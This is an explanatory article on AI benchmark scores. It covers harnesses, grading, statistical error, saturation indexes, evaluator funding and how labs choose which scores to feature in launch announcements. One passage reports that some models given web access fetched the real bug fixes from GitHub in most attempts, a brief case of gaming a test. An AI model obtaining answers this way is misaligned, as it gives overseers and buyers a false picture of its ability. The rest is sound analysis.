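# Benchmark saturation and developer-reported leads in coding, finance, law and cybersecurity

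## What a benchmark score measures and who produces it

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI models. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish a table of benchmark scores with almost every model they release. Most of these scores are developer-reported, meaning that the model's maker published them, whether or not anyone else has reproduced them. Older benchmarks were mostly exam questions with one right answer. Many current ones use professional tasks instead, such as repairing software, analysing a company's accounts, drafting a legal document or finding a security flaw.

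Businesses use these scores to decide which model to buy, but Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes cases in which models did worse in independent tests than in their developers' own reports. A score depends on much besides the model, so a lower independent score doesn't by itself mean that anyone cheated.

### From a task to a score

In June 2026 Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, released a benchmark called FrontierCode. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes one task based on jsonschema, an open-source C++ program that prints warnings from many places in its code. The model receives the code, the project's guidelines on testing, formatting and style, and a short written request. The request is to create a single function, LOG_WARNING, that sends every warning to the standard error stream with the prefix "warning:", and to use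 it everywhere.

A language model only produces text, so it needs a layer of software to open files and run programs. This software is called the harness (some researchers say "scaffold"). It passes the prompt to the model, runs the commands the model writes, returns the output, trims the history when it grows too long and determines when to stop. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs many benchmarks itself, explains in *FrontierCode 1.1* that the model works without human help inside a container, an isolated computing environment. The model reads files, edits them and runs tests. Its finished changes form a patch, which goes to the graders.

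Cognition's software first runs its own unit tests, small programs that check whether the code works correctly. It also checks automatically whether the project still builds and whether the patch changes unrelated files. Any tests that the model wrote must fail on the old code, because a test that passes there does not show that the change had any effect. A second language model then grades the patch against a rubric, a list of criteria written by one of the project's maintainers. Some criteria are blockers, which means the maintainer would reject a patch that failed them. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of criteria it meets.

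Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 consistently fails one of the blockers. Some of the warnings run over several lines, and the model calls LOG_WARNING for the first line, then writes the rest directly to the error stream. A user would see the same output, but the code now depends on LOG_WARNING always printing to that stream. A later change could alter that, so the patch receives no credit.

The same patch would very likely pass a benchmark that relies on unit tests alone. The best-known of these is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 bug fixes from twelve Python projects. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) explains that each task has a gold patch, the original human fix, which the model does not see. The model's patch must pass the tests that the bug used to break, and must not break a selection of tests that passed before. Nobody reads the code as part of the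 grading. *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), by the research organisation METR, reports that maintainers who read such patches would have rejected roughly half of those that passed. It adds that the agents, which dated from mid-2024 to late 2025, had no chance to revise their work after feedback, as a human developer would. Still, whether a patch passes the tests and whether a maintainer would accept it are different measurements, and both are reported to the public as a percentage of coding tasks solved.

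Legal memos and financial analyses usually can't be checked with a unit test, so the choice of grader matters even more. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* compares the options. Code-based checks are cheap and repeatable, but they can reject a valid answer that takes an unexpected form. Model graders can handle open-ended work, but they are somewhat inconsistent and need calibration against human experts, who are the most trusted graders and the most expensive. In one simulated airline task, Claude Opus 4.5 failed after finding a loophole in the booking policy that served the customer better than the expected answer did.

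### Why the same model gets different scores

The harness is the most discussed cause of differences in a model's score. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in a standardised harness and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product, on SWE-bench Pro, a harder relative of SWE-bench Verified. On SWE-bench Verified, Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports differences between harnesses of up to 11 percentage points for OpenAI's GPT-5 and up to 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese open model.

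Some of this may be chance, because a model rarely does exactly the same thing twice. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran seven models in three harnesses, then reran the same combinations with nothing changed. On the 45 hardest tasks of SWE-bench Verified, swapping the harness changed the outcome of 13% of tasks at the median, and so did rerunning the same setup. No harness came out ahead across all the models, though a few pairings showed large effects. On the larger set of easier tasks, the harness OpenCode trailed the other two by 8 to 9 points with one Qwen model, and this deficit coincided with replies being cut off at a length limit. On the hard tasks, it led one of the other harnesses by 14 points with a DeepSeek model. Liu and Han note that in earlier work, ten reruns of one setup spanned 2 to 6 points. The 9.5-point gap for Opus 4.5 is wider than that, so it is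 probably a real effect, but it is specific to that pairing of model and harness and can't be assumed for another. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) ran two models in three harnesses on 50 tasks and found pass rates within 8 points of each other, while the amount of text processed per solved task differed by a factor of 40.

Reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much computation a model uses before it answers, also affects scores. For FrontierCode, Cognition runs each model five times at every available effort level and publishes the highest average, regardless of what that level costs. Epoch AI found that one cloud provider did not receive the setting correctly from the intermediary that passed on the requests, and an open OpenAI model performed the same there at all three effort levels.

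A benchmark score can change greatly with the number of attempts allowed and how many must succeed. If a model succeeds on 75% of attempts at a task, then in three independent attempts it will succeed at least once about 98% of the time (pass@3) and all three times about 42% of the time (pass^3). Which figure is relevant depends on whether the user can easily discard failed attempts.

Time limits and hardware also affect scores. Vats and Golev allowed 15 minutes per attempt, and one model in OpenCode failed 10 of its 50 tasks by running out of time. It would presumably have completed a few of these with a longer limit. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* compares runs of the same model and harness on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, with different computing resources. The success rate was 6 points higher with unlimited resources than with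 the strictest allocation. Part of the gain came from fewer crashes, but ample memory also let the model install large software packages and solve tasks by brute force, so the test itself was to some degree different. Anthropic advises doubting any lead under 3 points until the two setups are known to match.

Internet access can invalidate a test by letting models look up the answers. The bug fixes in SWE-bench Verified are public, and in Liu and Han's early runs with web access, DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the real fix from the code-hosting site GitHub in 71% of attempts. Liu and Han discarded those runs and removed web access.

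Cutting the connection does not remove answers that were already in a model's training data. Exposure to a test's questions or answers during training is called contamination, and Brand and Denain rate the risk for SWE-bench Verified as high. The usual defence is a held-out set, which consists of test tasks that the benchmark's owner keeps private so that nobody can train on them. Cognition keeps FrontierCode's tasks private for this reason. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently, reports in *Intelligence Benchmarking* that five of the nine tests in its main index are private. However, outsiders cannot check private tasks for mistakes.

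### How large a lead has to be

Suppose a model passes 80% of 500 tasks. A different 500 tasks of the same kind would have given a slightly different figure. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the tasks as a random sample from a much larger pool and applies the standard formula for the error this introduces. With p for the pass rate and n for the number of tasks, the standard error, or typical size of the chance error, is

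√( p(1 − p) / n )

A score of 80% on 500 tasks has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500), or about 1.8 percentage points. If two models' results are independent and each has this error, the difference between their scores has a standard error of √(1.8² + 1.8²), or about 2.5 points. By the usual 95% convention, the difference has to exceed 1.96 standard errors, or roughly 5 points, before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. A reader who sees 83% beside 80% in a launch table therefore can't tell whether the first model is better.

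Results for each task allow a more precise estimate of whether a lead is real. Two models tend to pass and fail the same tasks, so much of the luck in the choice of tasks affects both scores equally and cancels out. The lead comes only from tasks that one model passes and the other fails. Suppose model A passes 400 of 500 tasks and model B passes 385, a lead of 3 points. If A alone passed 25 tasks and B alone passed 10, the standard error of the lead is about 1.2 points, and the lead is probably real. If A alone passed 55 and B alone passed 40, the standard error is about 1.9 points, and the same lead could be luck. In Miller's formula, a correlation of 0.5 between the two models' results cuts the standard error from 2.5 points to about 1.8, and a lead of 3.5 points is then large enough that luck is an unlikely explanation. Miller urges developers to publish these paired comparisons, because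 readers can't work them out from the two overall scores.

Averaging several runs also helps, because it reduces the part of the error that comes from the model's variability. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) gives the example of HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, where a task-by-task comparison has a standard error of about 4 points and averaging over repeated runs lowers it to 1 or 2. Repetition can't remove the error that comes from having few tasks, and several of the newer, harder tests have very few. The version of Terminal-Bench 4.0 that Artificial Analysis runs has 66. At a 50% pass rate, the formula gives a standard error of 6.2 points for one run. Artificial Analysis runs the test three times, which would still leave a standard error of about 4.6 points if difficulty is spread evenly from trivial to impossible.

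The formula may also understate the uncertainty for SWE-bench Verified. It assumes that the tasks are independent, but Brand and Denain point out that nearly half of them come from a single project, the web framework Django. A model that handles Django code well will do better on all of those tasks. Miller found that correcting for related questions tripled the standard error on one reading test. Differences in harness or hardware add further uncertainty, which more tasks would not average out.

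As models improve, a benchmark approaches saturation, when the best models score near the maximum and can no longer be distinguished statistically. On a benchmark of 500 tasks, two models scoring around 95% can improve by only about 5 points, but their scores must differ by about 2.7 points to be statistically distinguishable, if treated as independent.

### Who makes the tests, who runs them and who pays

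Model developers depend on investors and paying customers, so a high score also serves as advertising. Developers also help make the tests. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* describes how OpenAI worked with the academics who created the original SWE-bench to address tasks that were hard or impossible to solve and had made models look weaker than they were. The repair was reasonable, and OpenAI's own models were among those that stood to gain. Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models, released Terminal-Bench Pro, the source of Vats and Golev's 50 tasks.

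University groups, which depend largely on research grants, built many of the older benchmarks. Data vendors build others. Scale AI, which made SWE-bench Pro, sells training data to the labs whose models it ranks. The labs' business customers also build benchmarks. Cognition, which made FrontierCode, builds its product, Devin, on language models and gains if those models get better at the work Devin does. It has opened FrontierCode to all model developers in the hope of helping them improve their models. Its interest in better models gives it a reason to make the test realistic, and perhaps also a reason to favour the kind of work Devin does.

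Independent evaluators test models they did not build, and most of these evaluators are businesses too. In an interview for Latent Space's *Artificial Analysis* (2026), the founders of Artificial Analysis said that large companies subscribe to its reports on which AI systems to use, and that AI companies pay it for private benchmarking. They said nobody pays to appear on the public website. Artificial Analysis' *Access the world's leading insights on AI* lists a subscription for small organisations at $417 a month per seat, and the company also offers model labs "private benchmarking and launch support".

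Vals AI, which focuses on professional work such as finance and law, sells evaluations to businesses, as well as a tool for building custom coding benchmarks. Krishnan (2026) announced in *Series A* that Vals AI had raised $40 million at a valuation of $400 million, in a round led by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI had all cited its results in the documents that accompany their models. Andreessen Horowitz also has a stake in LMArena, which ranks models by users' votes and helps developers measure the quality of their models' output. SiliconANGLE's *AI evaluation startup LMArena raises $150M at $1.7B valuation* (2026) reports that LMArena raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.7 billion. There are also smaller ties. According to Vals AI's *AI Benchmarks for Real-World Tasks*, four search companies are partners in its index of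 search tools, although Vals AI runs the tests itself with the same settings for each. OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many models, paid for the computing credits in Epoch AI's comparison of model providers, and Epoch AI says it kept full editorial control.

Evaluators thus sell services to companies they rank and need those companies' cooperation, though none of this shows that any evaluator has skewed a result. Labs sometimes give Artificial Analysis a private endpoint, a connection to a model separate from the one ordinary customers use, which allows results to be ready on launch day. A lab could in principle put a stronger model behind that connection than the one it sells. To guard against this, Artificial Analysis opens accounts without its name and repeats the tests as an ordinary customer. Its co-founder Micah Hill-Smith said that no lab had ever objected, since each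 wants to be sure that its competitors cannot manipulate the results either.

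## How quickly benchmarks stop separating models

The paper that introduced the MATH problems in March 2021 reported that the best model it tested, GPT-2, solved 6.9% of them. By 2025, OpenAI's o3 led the leaderboard for MATH-500, a selection of 500 of these competition problems, with 99.2% solved. The fifth-best model solved 98.2%, or five fewer problems. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) gathered similar figures for 60 text-based benchmarks to find out how often the top models score this close together and which kinds of test continue to separate them longest.

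Most of the 60 benchmarks came from developers' own documents. The researchers found 190 benchmarks in 61 technical reports and model cards that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Alibaba and other large developers published between January 2022 and November 2025. They kept only those that at least five reports used and that had clear scoring and a reasonably current leaderboard. They then added two from highly cited papers and a few more, such as multilingual tests, to fill gaps. The sample therefore leans towards tests that labs like to report. This makes it useful to readers of launch tables, but it may not represent benchmarks in general.

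Twenty-three researchers annotated the benchmarks. The study relates saturation to 14 properties, including age, number of questions, citations, languages, answer format, known faults, how people or programs wrote the questions, and whether the answers are public.

### The saturation index

Benchmark papers seldom estimate the chance error in the gap between two scores. According to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation problems, a review of 445 benchmark articles found that 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results. Akhtar and colleagues therefore had to estimate the error themselves. With s₁ for the best score, s₅ for the fifth-best (both as fractions) and n for the number of questions, they define

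R = (s₁ − s₅) / √( s₁(1 − s₁)/√n + s₅(1 − s₅)/√n )

The denominator is the usual standard error of a difference between two scores, except with √n in place of n. The saturation index is exp(−R²), which equals 1 when the top five models tie and falls towards 0 as their scores diverge.

The study labels an index from 0.7 to 0.9 high and an index of 0.9 or more very high. If the gap is half a standard error (R = 0.5), the index is 0.78, which is high. At R = 1 it is 0.37 (moderate), and at R = 2 it is 0.02 (low). On MATH-500, the gap is 0.01 and the standard error is 0.034, so R is 0.30 and the index is 0.92, which is very high.

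Akhtar and colleagues chose √n because their benchmarks range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand, and the ordinary formula would give the largest benchmarks tiny standard errors and hence very low saturation. But with √n, the 500 problems of MATH-500 count as only about 22. With the ordinary formula, the standard error shrinks to 0.007, R rises to 1.4 and the index drops to 0.14. This changes the label from "very high" to "low", although a gap of 1.4 standard errors is still too small to rule out luck.

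The ordinary formula isn't clearly better, because it suits two models picked in advance, not the best and worst of five. Five equally good models with independent errors would show an average gap of about 1.6 standard errors between first and fifth by chance, and the index would rate that tie as low saturation too. When the researchers replaced √n with n, only 18% of benchmarks kept their label, but their order from most to least saturated barely changed (a rank correlation of 0.92). It is therefore fairly safe to say which benchmarks are more saturated than others, but the number counted as saturated depends heavily on the formula.

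### Saturation and stagnation

Top models can cluster well below a perfect score. LiveBench, a test whose makers update it regularly to avoid contamination, has an index of 0.99, higher than that of MATH-500, yet its leading models score only about 79%. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation. They call a benchmark saturated only when the top models are statistically alike and their scores are close to the highest the benchmark allows. When the top models are alike but score lower, the cause may be a shared weakness in current models, a noisy test or faulty questions. A new kind of model may still pull ahead, as reasoning models and models with tools have done before.

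Whether a benchmark has saturated or stagnated matters to anyone choosing a model. If a well-made test is saturated, the models can do the task, and the buyer can choose by price or speed. If it has stagnated, none of the models can do the task reliably, and models with equal scores may fail in different ways.

However, the index measures only the first condition. It does not estimate the ceiling, because the study uses the best score so far in place of the maximum. Five models tied at 40% would produce nearly the same index as five tied at 95%. The study's count of saturated benchmarks therefore includes stagnated ones, and the authors acknowledge that the two are often hard to tell apart in practice.

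### Which tests last

Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had high or very high saturation, 14 of them very high. Among benchmarks less than 24 months old, 42.9% already had high or very high saturation, which means that, by this index, they stopped separating the leading models within two years. The share was 54.5% among benchmarks older than 60 months, but this rise with age is not statistically significant.

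Akhtar and colleagues tested six hypotheses about the causes:

| Expected to saturate faster | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Public tests (56) | Private tests (4) | No meaningful difference |
| English-only tests (44) | Multilingual tests (16) | More saturated, but also 16 months older on average |
| Synthetic or partly synthetic tests | Human-written tests | Expert-written tests held up better at similar ages; synthetic tests show little saturation so far, but are new |
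| Fixed answer choices (28) | Free-form answers (31) | No meaningful difference |
| Older, widely used tests | Newer, less used tests | Age had a modest effect; citations had no significant effect after adjustment for age |
| Questions built from templates (14) | Freely written questions (46) | No significant difference |

In a joint analysis of all these factors, age and the number of questions had the most consistent effects, with larger tests less saturated. Part of the effect of size comes from how the index is defined. Its formula includes the number of questions, so the same gap between models gives a lower index on a larger test. The advice to use more questions is still sound, as Miller's error formula shows.

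Expert curation looks like the most useful design choice for slowing saturation. ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, and BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, both remained unsaturated after years of exposure. But the expert-written and crowdsourced tests in the sample also differ in age, so the study can't fully separate the effect of question quality from that of newness.

Akhtar and colleagues reject the hypothesis that public tests saturate faster than private ones, and advise benchmark makers not to rely on secrecy alone. Their finding deserves more doubt than they give it, because the comparison includes only four private tests. If two of the four were saturated, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate among such tests would run from about 7% to 93%. A sample this small could easily miss a strong effect of secrecy, whether it slows saturation or speeds it up.

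Private, held-out tests are meant to guard against contamination, which is a real risk, not to keep the saturation index low. Akhtar and colleagues cite an analysis that found GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had been exposed to about 4.7 million benchmark samples. A private test can still reach its ceiling because models have learned to do the task. Contamination can even make a test look less saturated. If one of five developers trains on the answers, its model pulls ahead, the gap grows and the index falls. The study is a good reason not to expect a private test to last forever, but it contains almost no evidence on whether scores from private tests are more trustworthy, which is the stronger argument for them.

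### How one index replaces its tests

Artificial Analysis combines several benchmarks into one Intelligence Index, and its revisions show how an evaluator handles saturation when customers expect a current ranking. Version 5 of the index consists of nine tests, which Artificial Analysis weights as follows:

| Test | What the model does | Weight | Private |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase | Completes linked tasks in long office projects | 15% | Yes |
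| AutomationBench-AA | Automates workflows in business software | 5% | Yes |
| GDP.pdf | Answers questions about long PDF documents | 5% | No |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes code in open-source projects | 15% | Yes |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Carries out command-line tasks | 10% | No |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | Carries out scientific research tasks in a terminal | 15% | No |
| CritPt v2, hard subset | Solves research-level physics problems | 10% | Yes |
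| AA-Omniscience | Recalls facts without inventing answers | 15% | Yes |
| HLE-Diamond | Answers expert exam questions | 10% | No |

On 4 September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, saying that models had saturated it. The test dates from November 2023, when GPT-4 scored 38.8%, so it remained useful for less than three years. The same update gave more weight to held-out tests "to prevent gaming".

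The next revision came less than eight weeks later, on 27 October. Artificial Analysis (2026) removed SciCode, a test of scientific programming, and AA-LCR, a test of reasoning over long texts. Both are now on its legacy list. It also removed GDPval-AA, a test of professional work that it still runs separately. It replaced the physics test CritPt, Humanity's Last Exam and AA-Omniscience with harder or cleaner versions. The new version of AA-Omniscience drops saturated and public questions and adds new ones. The legacy list also includes tests that had left the index before the October revision: MATH-500, AIME 2025 (a mathematics competition), MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice questions on many subjects), LiveCodeBench (programming problems), two simulated customer-service tests, τ²-Bench Telecom and τ³-Banking, and earlier versions of Terminal-Bench and FrontierCode.

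The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI created Humanity's Last Exam to counter saturation, according to Epoch AI. Nearly 1,000 experts contributed its 2,500 questions, competing for a $500,000 prize pool. Akhtar and colleagues gave it an index of 0.22 and cited it as an example of a test that still works. Artificial Analysis nevertheless replaced it with HLE-Diamond, a refined version of 1,000 questions. A test that still separates models can need repair, because separation alone doesn't show that its questions and answers are good.

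The October revision also changed the standings. Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58 points, ahead of GPT-6 Astra with 57 and GPT-6.1 Sol with 55. The leader's advantage over the best open-weights model (one that anyone can download, or soon will be able to) grew from 3 points to 12, most likely because of the new tests and not any sudden change in the models. The old tests may have compressed scores near the top, makers of open models may have tuned them more closely to public tests, or the new selection may contain more of the long, tool-using work at which the closed models are better. Under either of the first two explanations, the old 3-point gap would be misleading. Under the third, both gaps would be accurate for the different mixes of tasks they cover.

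Harder tests also tend to have few tasks, which makes their scores less precise. Six of the nine tests in version 5, with 70% of the weight, have 132 tasks or fewer. The CritPt subset has 40, so one run at a 50% pass rate has a standard error of about 8 points. Artificial Analysis makes five runs, but repetition can't remove the part of the error that comes from having so few problems. Akhtar and colleagues recommend larger tests for this reason. In professional work, though, each task may take an expert days to write and check, so test makers usually have to choose between many easy tasks and a few hard ones.

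### Keeping the questions and changing the score

Replacing a test is expensive, so some researchers have tried to get more information out of easy questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) presents a Google DeepMind benchmark of 544 simple questions, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four closely related variants. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. Scored this way, the test would have been nearly saturated on release.

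The main score is stricter, because a model gets credit for a family only if it answers all four variants correctly on repeated attempts. The top five models averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. They all scored 100% when they only had to succeed within four attempts. The models could therefore answer the questions, but not every time, which is a serious weakness in an agent that has to complete a long chain of simple steps without supervision.

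A stricter scoring rule can spread scores out without separating models better, because it magnifies chance differences as well as real ones. Suppose the 500 problems in MATH-500 were divided at random into 125 groups of four, with credit only when all four answers were correct. If errors are independent, the best model's score would fall from 99.2% to about 96.8% and the fifth-best model's from 98.2% to about 93.0%. The gap would grow from 1 point to nearly 4, but the standard error would also grow about fourfold, so the gap would still be 1.4 standard errors. The stricter rule adds information only if models with similar averages fail in different ways, for example if one always misses the same few questions while another has a small chance of missing each of many.

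Scoring by family instead of by question seems to help Humanity's First Exam separate models. By the usual formula, the gap between 98% and 96% on 544 questions is about 1.9 standard errors, which overstates the separation because the variants within a family are related. The gap between 92.4% and 80.5% on 136 families is about 2.9 standard errors. The change would also lower the test's score on Akhtar and colleagues' saturation index from roughly 0.85 (high) to 0.48 (moderate). The best model is probably more consistent than the fifth-best, but neighbours in the ranking are on average only 3 points apart, with a standard error of about 4, so their order could still be due to chance.

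The 85.8% does not estimate how reliable these models are on everyday questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five earlier models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI got it wrong at least once in four tries. The test also relies heavily on pictures. Rojas (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* that 316 of the 544 questions use them. Errors of visual perception made up 73% of wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with these than with text.

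Other evidence suggests that the visual weakness is real and not a product of how Google chose its questions. *HumanSightBench* (2026) reports accuracy between 4.6% and 27.5% on counting tasks, and 16% of its 2,876 items were answered incorrectly by all eight models in all three runs. A test of these abilities can separate models without a special scoring rule if the pictures are hard enough.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first on Google's exam with 92.4%, according to Faisal (2026) in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*. That is some reassurance about a benchmark whose maker also competes on it. In addition, 432 of the questions are private, which makes it harder for outside developers to train on them.

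*SEAL* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a proposal from ByteDance and City University of Hong Kong, needs no new answers from the models. It uses a language model to judge the existing answers of eight closely matched models on each of four saturated tests. For each question, one call to the judge sorts the eight answers into rough tiers. The answers then enter a knockout tournament, in which the judge compares each pair against fixed principles and a checklist. After each round, another call makes the checklist more detailed, so the strongest answers are compared in the most detail. For example, one programming task requires the function to check that its inputs are whole numbers. Over the rounds, a vague checklist item about handling untested details became specific checks, such as whether the code examines all three inputs and rejects 3.0.

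Chen and colleagues compared SEAL's rankings with those from judging all 28 possible pairs. The rank correlations were between 0.83 and 1.00, and the winner was the same on all four tests. SEAL used about 12 calls per question instead of 28, and on the programming test HumanEval it cost $59 instead of $174.

These results show that the tournament is a good shortcut to full pairwise judging, but not that the judge is right, because the standard of comparison also comes from a language model's judgments. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that each have one correct number as the answer, the ranking by correct answers had a correlation of −0.57 with the ranking from full judging. Some of that disagreement must be noise, since the eight models were almost tied. But the judge was also rewarding something other than the correct number, perhaps a clearer explanation, which may not matter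 to a buyer who wants correct arithmetic. Chen and colleagues warn that a wider spread of scores doesn't make a ranking valid. In their results, for example, asking the judge to rank all eight answers in one call spread the HumanEval scores almost ten times as widely as the original metric, but matched full judging less well than SEAL did.

The consistency score is easier to defend than SEAL because each answer is still right or wrong and the stricter rule reflects a need that many users have. However, it requires new runs and carefully matched variants, while SEAL can use old results. If human experts confirmed the judge's preferences, SEAL would suit tasks where quality means more than passing a test, such as writing code that someone has to maintain. Without that check, a developer using SEAL to announce a lead could choose the judge and the principles as well as the benchmark.

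## How labs choose the scores in a launch announcement

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* (2026) has a table of nine benchmarks near the top and eight more tables at the end, with 37 rows that include the same nine benchmarks. Eight rows in the top table include a score for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 or Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and GPT-5.5 trails in only one, BrowseComp, which tests finding obscure facts online. The more expensive GPT-5.5 Pro beats both rivals on that test. The tables at the end add 16 rows with a rival's score, and GPT-5.5 trails in 10 of them. If eight of these 24 rows were picked at random, the chance that GPT-5.5 would trail in at most one would be about 3%.

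OpenAI published the results where GPT-5.5 trailed rival models, but put nearly all of them at the end of the announcement. The main text presents GPT-5.5's 58.6% on SWE-Bench Pro as an improvement on "previous models", and only the final tables show that Opus 4.7 scored 64.3%.

The same count for two later launches, leaving out tests of safety behaviour, gives this:

| Table | Rows with another company's score | Rows in which another company leads |
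|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, top table (April) | 8 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5, additional rows at the end | 16 | 10 |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, summary table (June) | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-6 Astra, all tables (September) | 26 | 5 |

The June figures come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical document released with Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are two configurations of the same model. Anyone can use Fable 5, but its safety filters pass some requests to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 lacks some of those filters and is available only to vetted partners. In 15 of the summary table's 26 rows, Anthropic gives a score for Mythos 5 but not for Fable 5. Anthropic says the two perform about equally when the filters aren't triggered.

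Fable 5 came second to Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash on Finance Agent, a test by Vals AI. Anthropic reports this almost forty pages after the summary table and does not give Gemini's score. Anthropic also compared its models with GPT-5.5 but not with GPT-5.5 Pro, which costs six times as much per token. This helped on BrowseComp, where a single Mythos 5 agent scored 88.0%, ahead of GPT-5.5 (84.4%) but behind GPT-5.5 Pro (90.1%). A team of Mythos 5 agents scored 93.3%, so Anthropic would still have led if it had compared that expensive setup with GPT-5.5 Pro.

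OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* calls the September model the world's "most intelligent and aligned". OpenAI put five charts at the top, and Astra leads on all of them: Terminal-Bench Science, ARC-AGI-3 (where its 99.9% needs separate discussion), FrontierMath Tier 4, Terminal-Bench 4.0 and AutomationBench. Elsewhere in the tables Astra has five losses, including two on Artificial Analysis' composite indexes, the broadest measures shown. On the Intelligence Index as it stood then, Astra scored 61.2 and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 65.7, which is hard to reconcile with calling Astra the most intelligent model. On the other index, which covers coding agents, Astra trailed Claude Opus 5 by only 1.1 points.

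OpenAI's tables for Astra include three Claude models and a Gemini model, but The Next Web's *OpenAI's new model aces the benchmarks* (2026) said that OpenAI had compared Astra with its own previous model and not with the latest from Anthropic or Google. The mistake is understandable, since OpenAI's text mostly compares Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

By November, OpenAI was competing on price as much as on scores. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026), OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra beat Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multistep professional work, at 5% of the cost. On FrontierCode 2.0, it compared its two new models with each other and reported that the cheaper one, Sol, came within half a point of Astra at a fifth of the cost. *GPT-6.2 Astra & Sol vs Claude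 Opus 5.5* (Aleinikov, 2026) lists 42.8% for Astra on that test and 45.5% for Claude Opus 5.5, which costs half as much per token as Astra.

Outside tests supported the claims about cost fairly well. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models now achieve the best available score at most levels of cost per task. Astra rose 5 points on the Intelligence Index, to second place behind Fable 5.2.

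### Which tests come and go

Only one of the nine tests at the top of the GPT-5.5 announcement appears unchanged in the tables for GPT-6 Astra, less than five months later:

| Test in April | GPT-5.5 | In September | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 82.7% | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 57.9% |
| Expert-SWE (Internal) | 73.1% | Absent | |
| GDPval | 84.9% | Absent | |
| OSWorld-Verified | 78.7% | OSWorld 2.0 | 72.6% |
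| Toolathlon | 55.6% | Absent | |
| BrowseComp | 84.4% | Unchanged | 91.5% |
| FrontierMath Tier 1–3 | 51.7% | Absent | |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | 35.4% | Version 2 | 97.6% |
| CyberGym | 81.8% | Absent | |

Readers can't tell from these two announcements how much OpenAI's models improved at command-line work, because the later score, which is lower, comes from a harder test.

Labs have a good reason to replace saturated tests. In its June document, Anthropic reports 94.1% on GPQA Diamond, calls the test saturated and says it plans to stop reporting the score. The document also includes FrontierCode, which was new that month, and Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark, which came out in May. The best models still got less than half of the maximum score on both. Other tests turn out to be faulty, as OpenAI concluded about SWE-Bench Pro in July.

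Between April and September, OpenAI dropped tests it had won about as readily as tests it had lost, so its tables don't support the general explanation that labs drop the tests they lose. Of the 11 rows in which GPT-5.5 trailed a rival in April, 4 were still there in September. Of the 13 in which it led, 5 were still there, 3 of them as newer versions. GraphWalks, a test of tracing links through a very long text, does look like a test dropped because of a loss. OpenAI created it, but GPT-5.5 trailed Claude models on three of its four rows in April, and by September the test had gone from OpenAI's tables.

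The additions look similar. Among the rows that include a rival's score, Astra trailed in 1 of the 5 that OpenAI carried over unchanged and in 4 of the 21 others. These numbers are small, and they exclude any tests that OpenAI ran but never published. Still, the visible favouritism in these two announcements is mostly in what OpenAI put at the top.

### Copied scores and re-run scores

A developer can include other companies' models in its announcement by copying their published scores or by testing the models itself. Anthropic says it generally took rival models' scores from their developers or from public leaderboards, and ran some tests itself. For example, GPT-5.5's scores for SWE-Bench Pro, OSWorld-Verified and BrowseComp are identical in OpenAI's April announcement and Anthropic's June table.

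Copying a competitor's published score has the advantage that the competitor chose settings that suit its own model, but those settings may differ from the lab's own. Anthropic changed the scoring on GraphWalks so that a model gets full credit, instead of none, for returning an empty list when that is the correct answer. It also reworded an ambiguous instruction. Both changes seem sensible, but Anthropic then put Mythos 5's 91.1% beside the 73.7% that OpenAI had published for GPT-5.5, and OpenAI mentions no such corrections. Some of the 17-point gap may come from the scoring.

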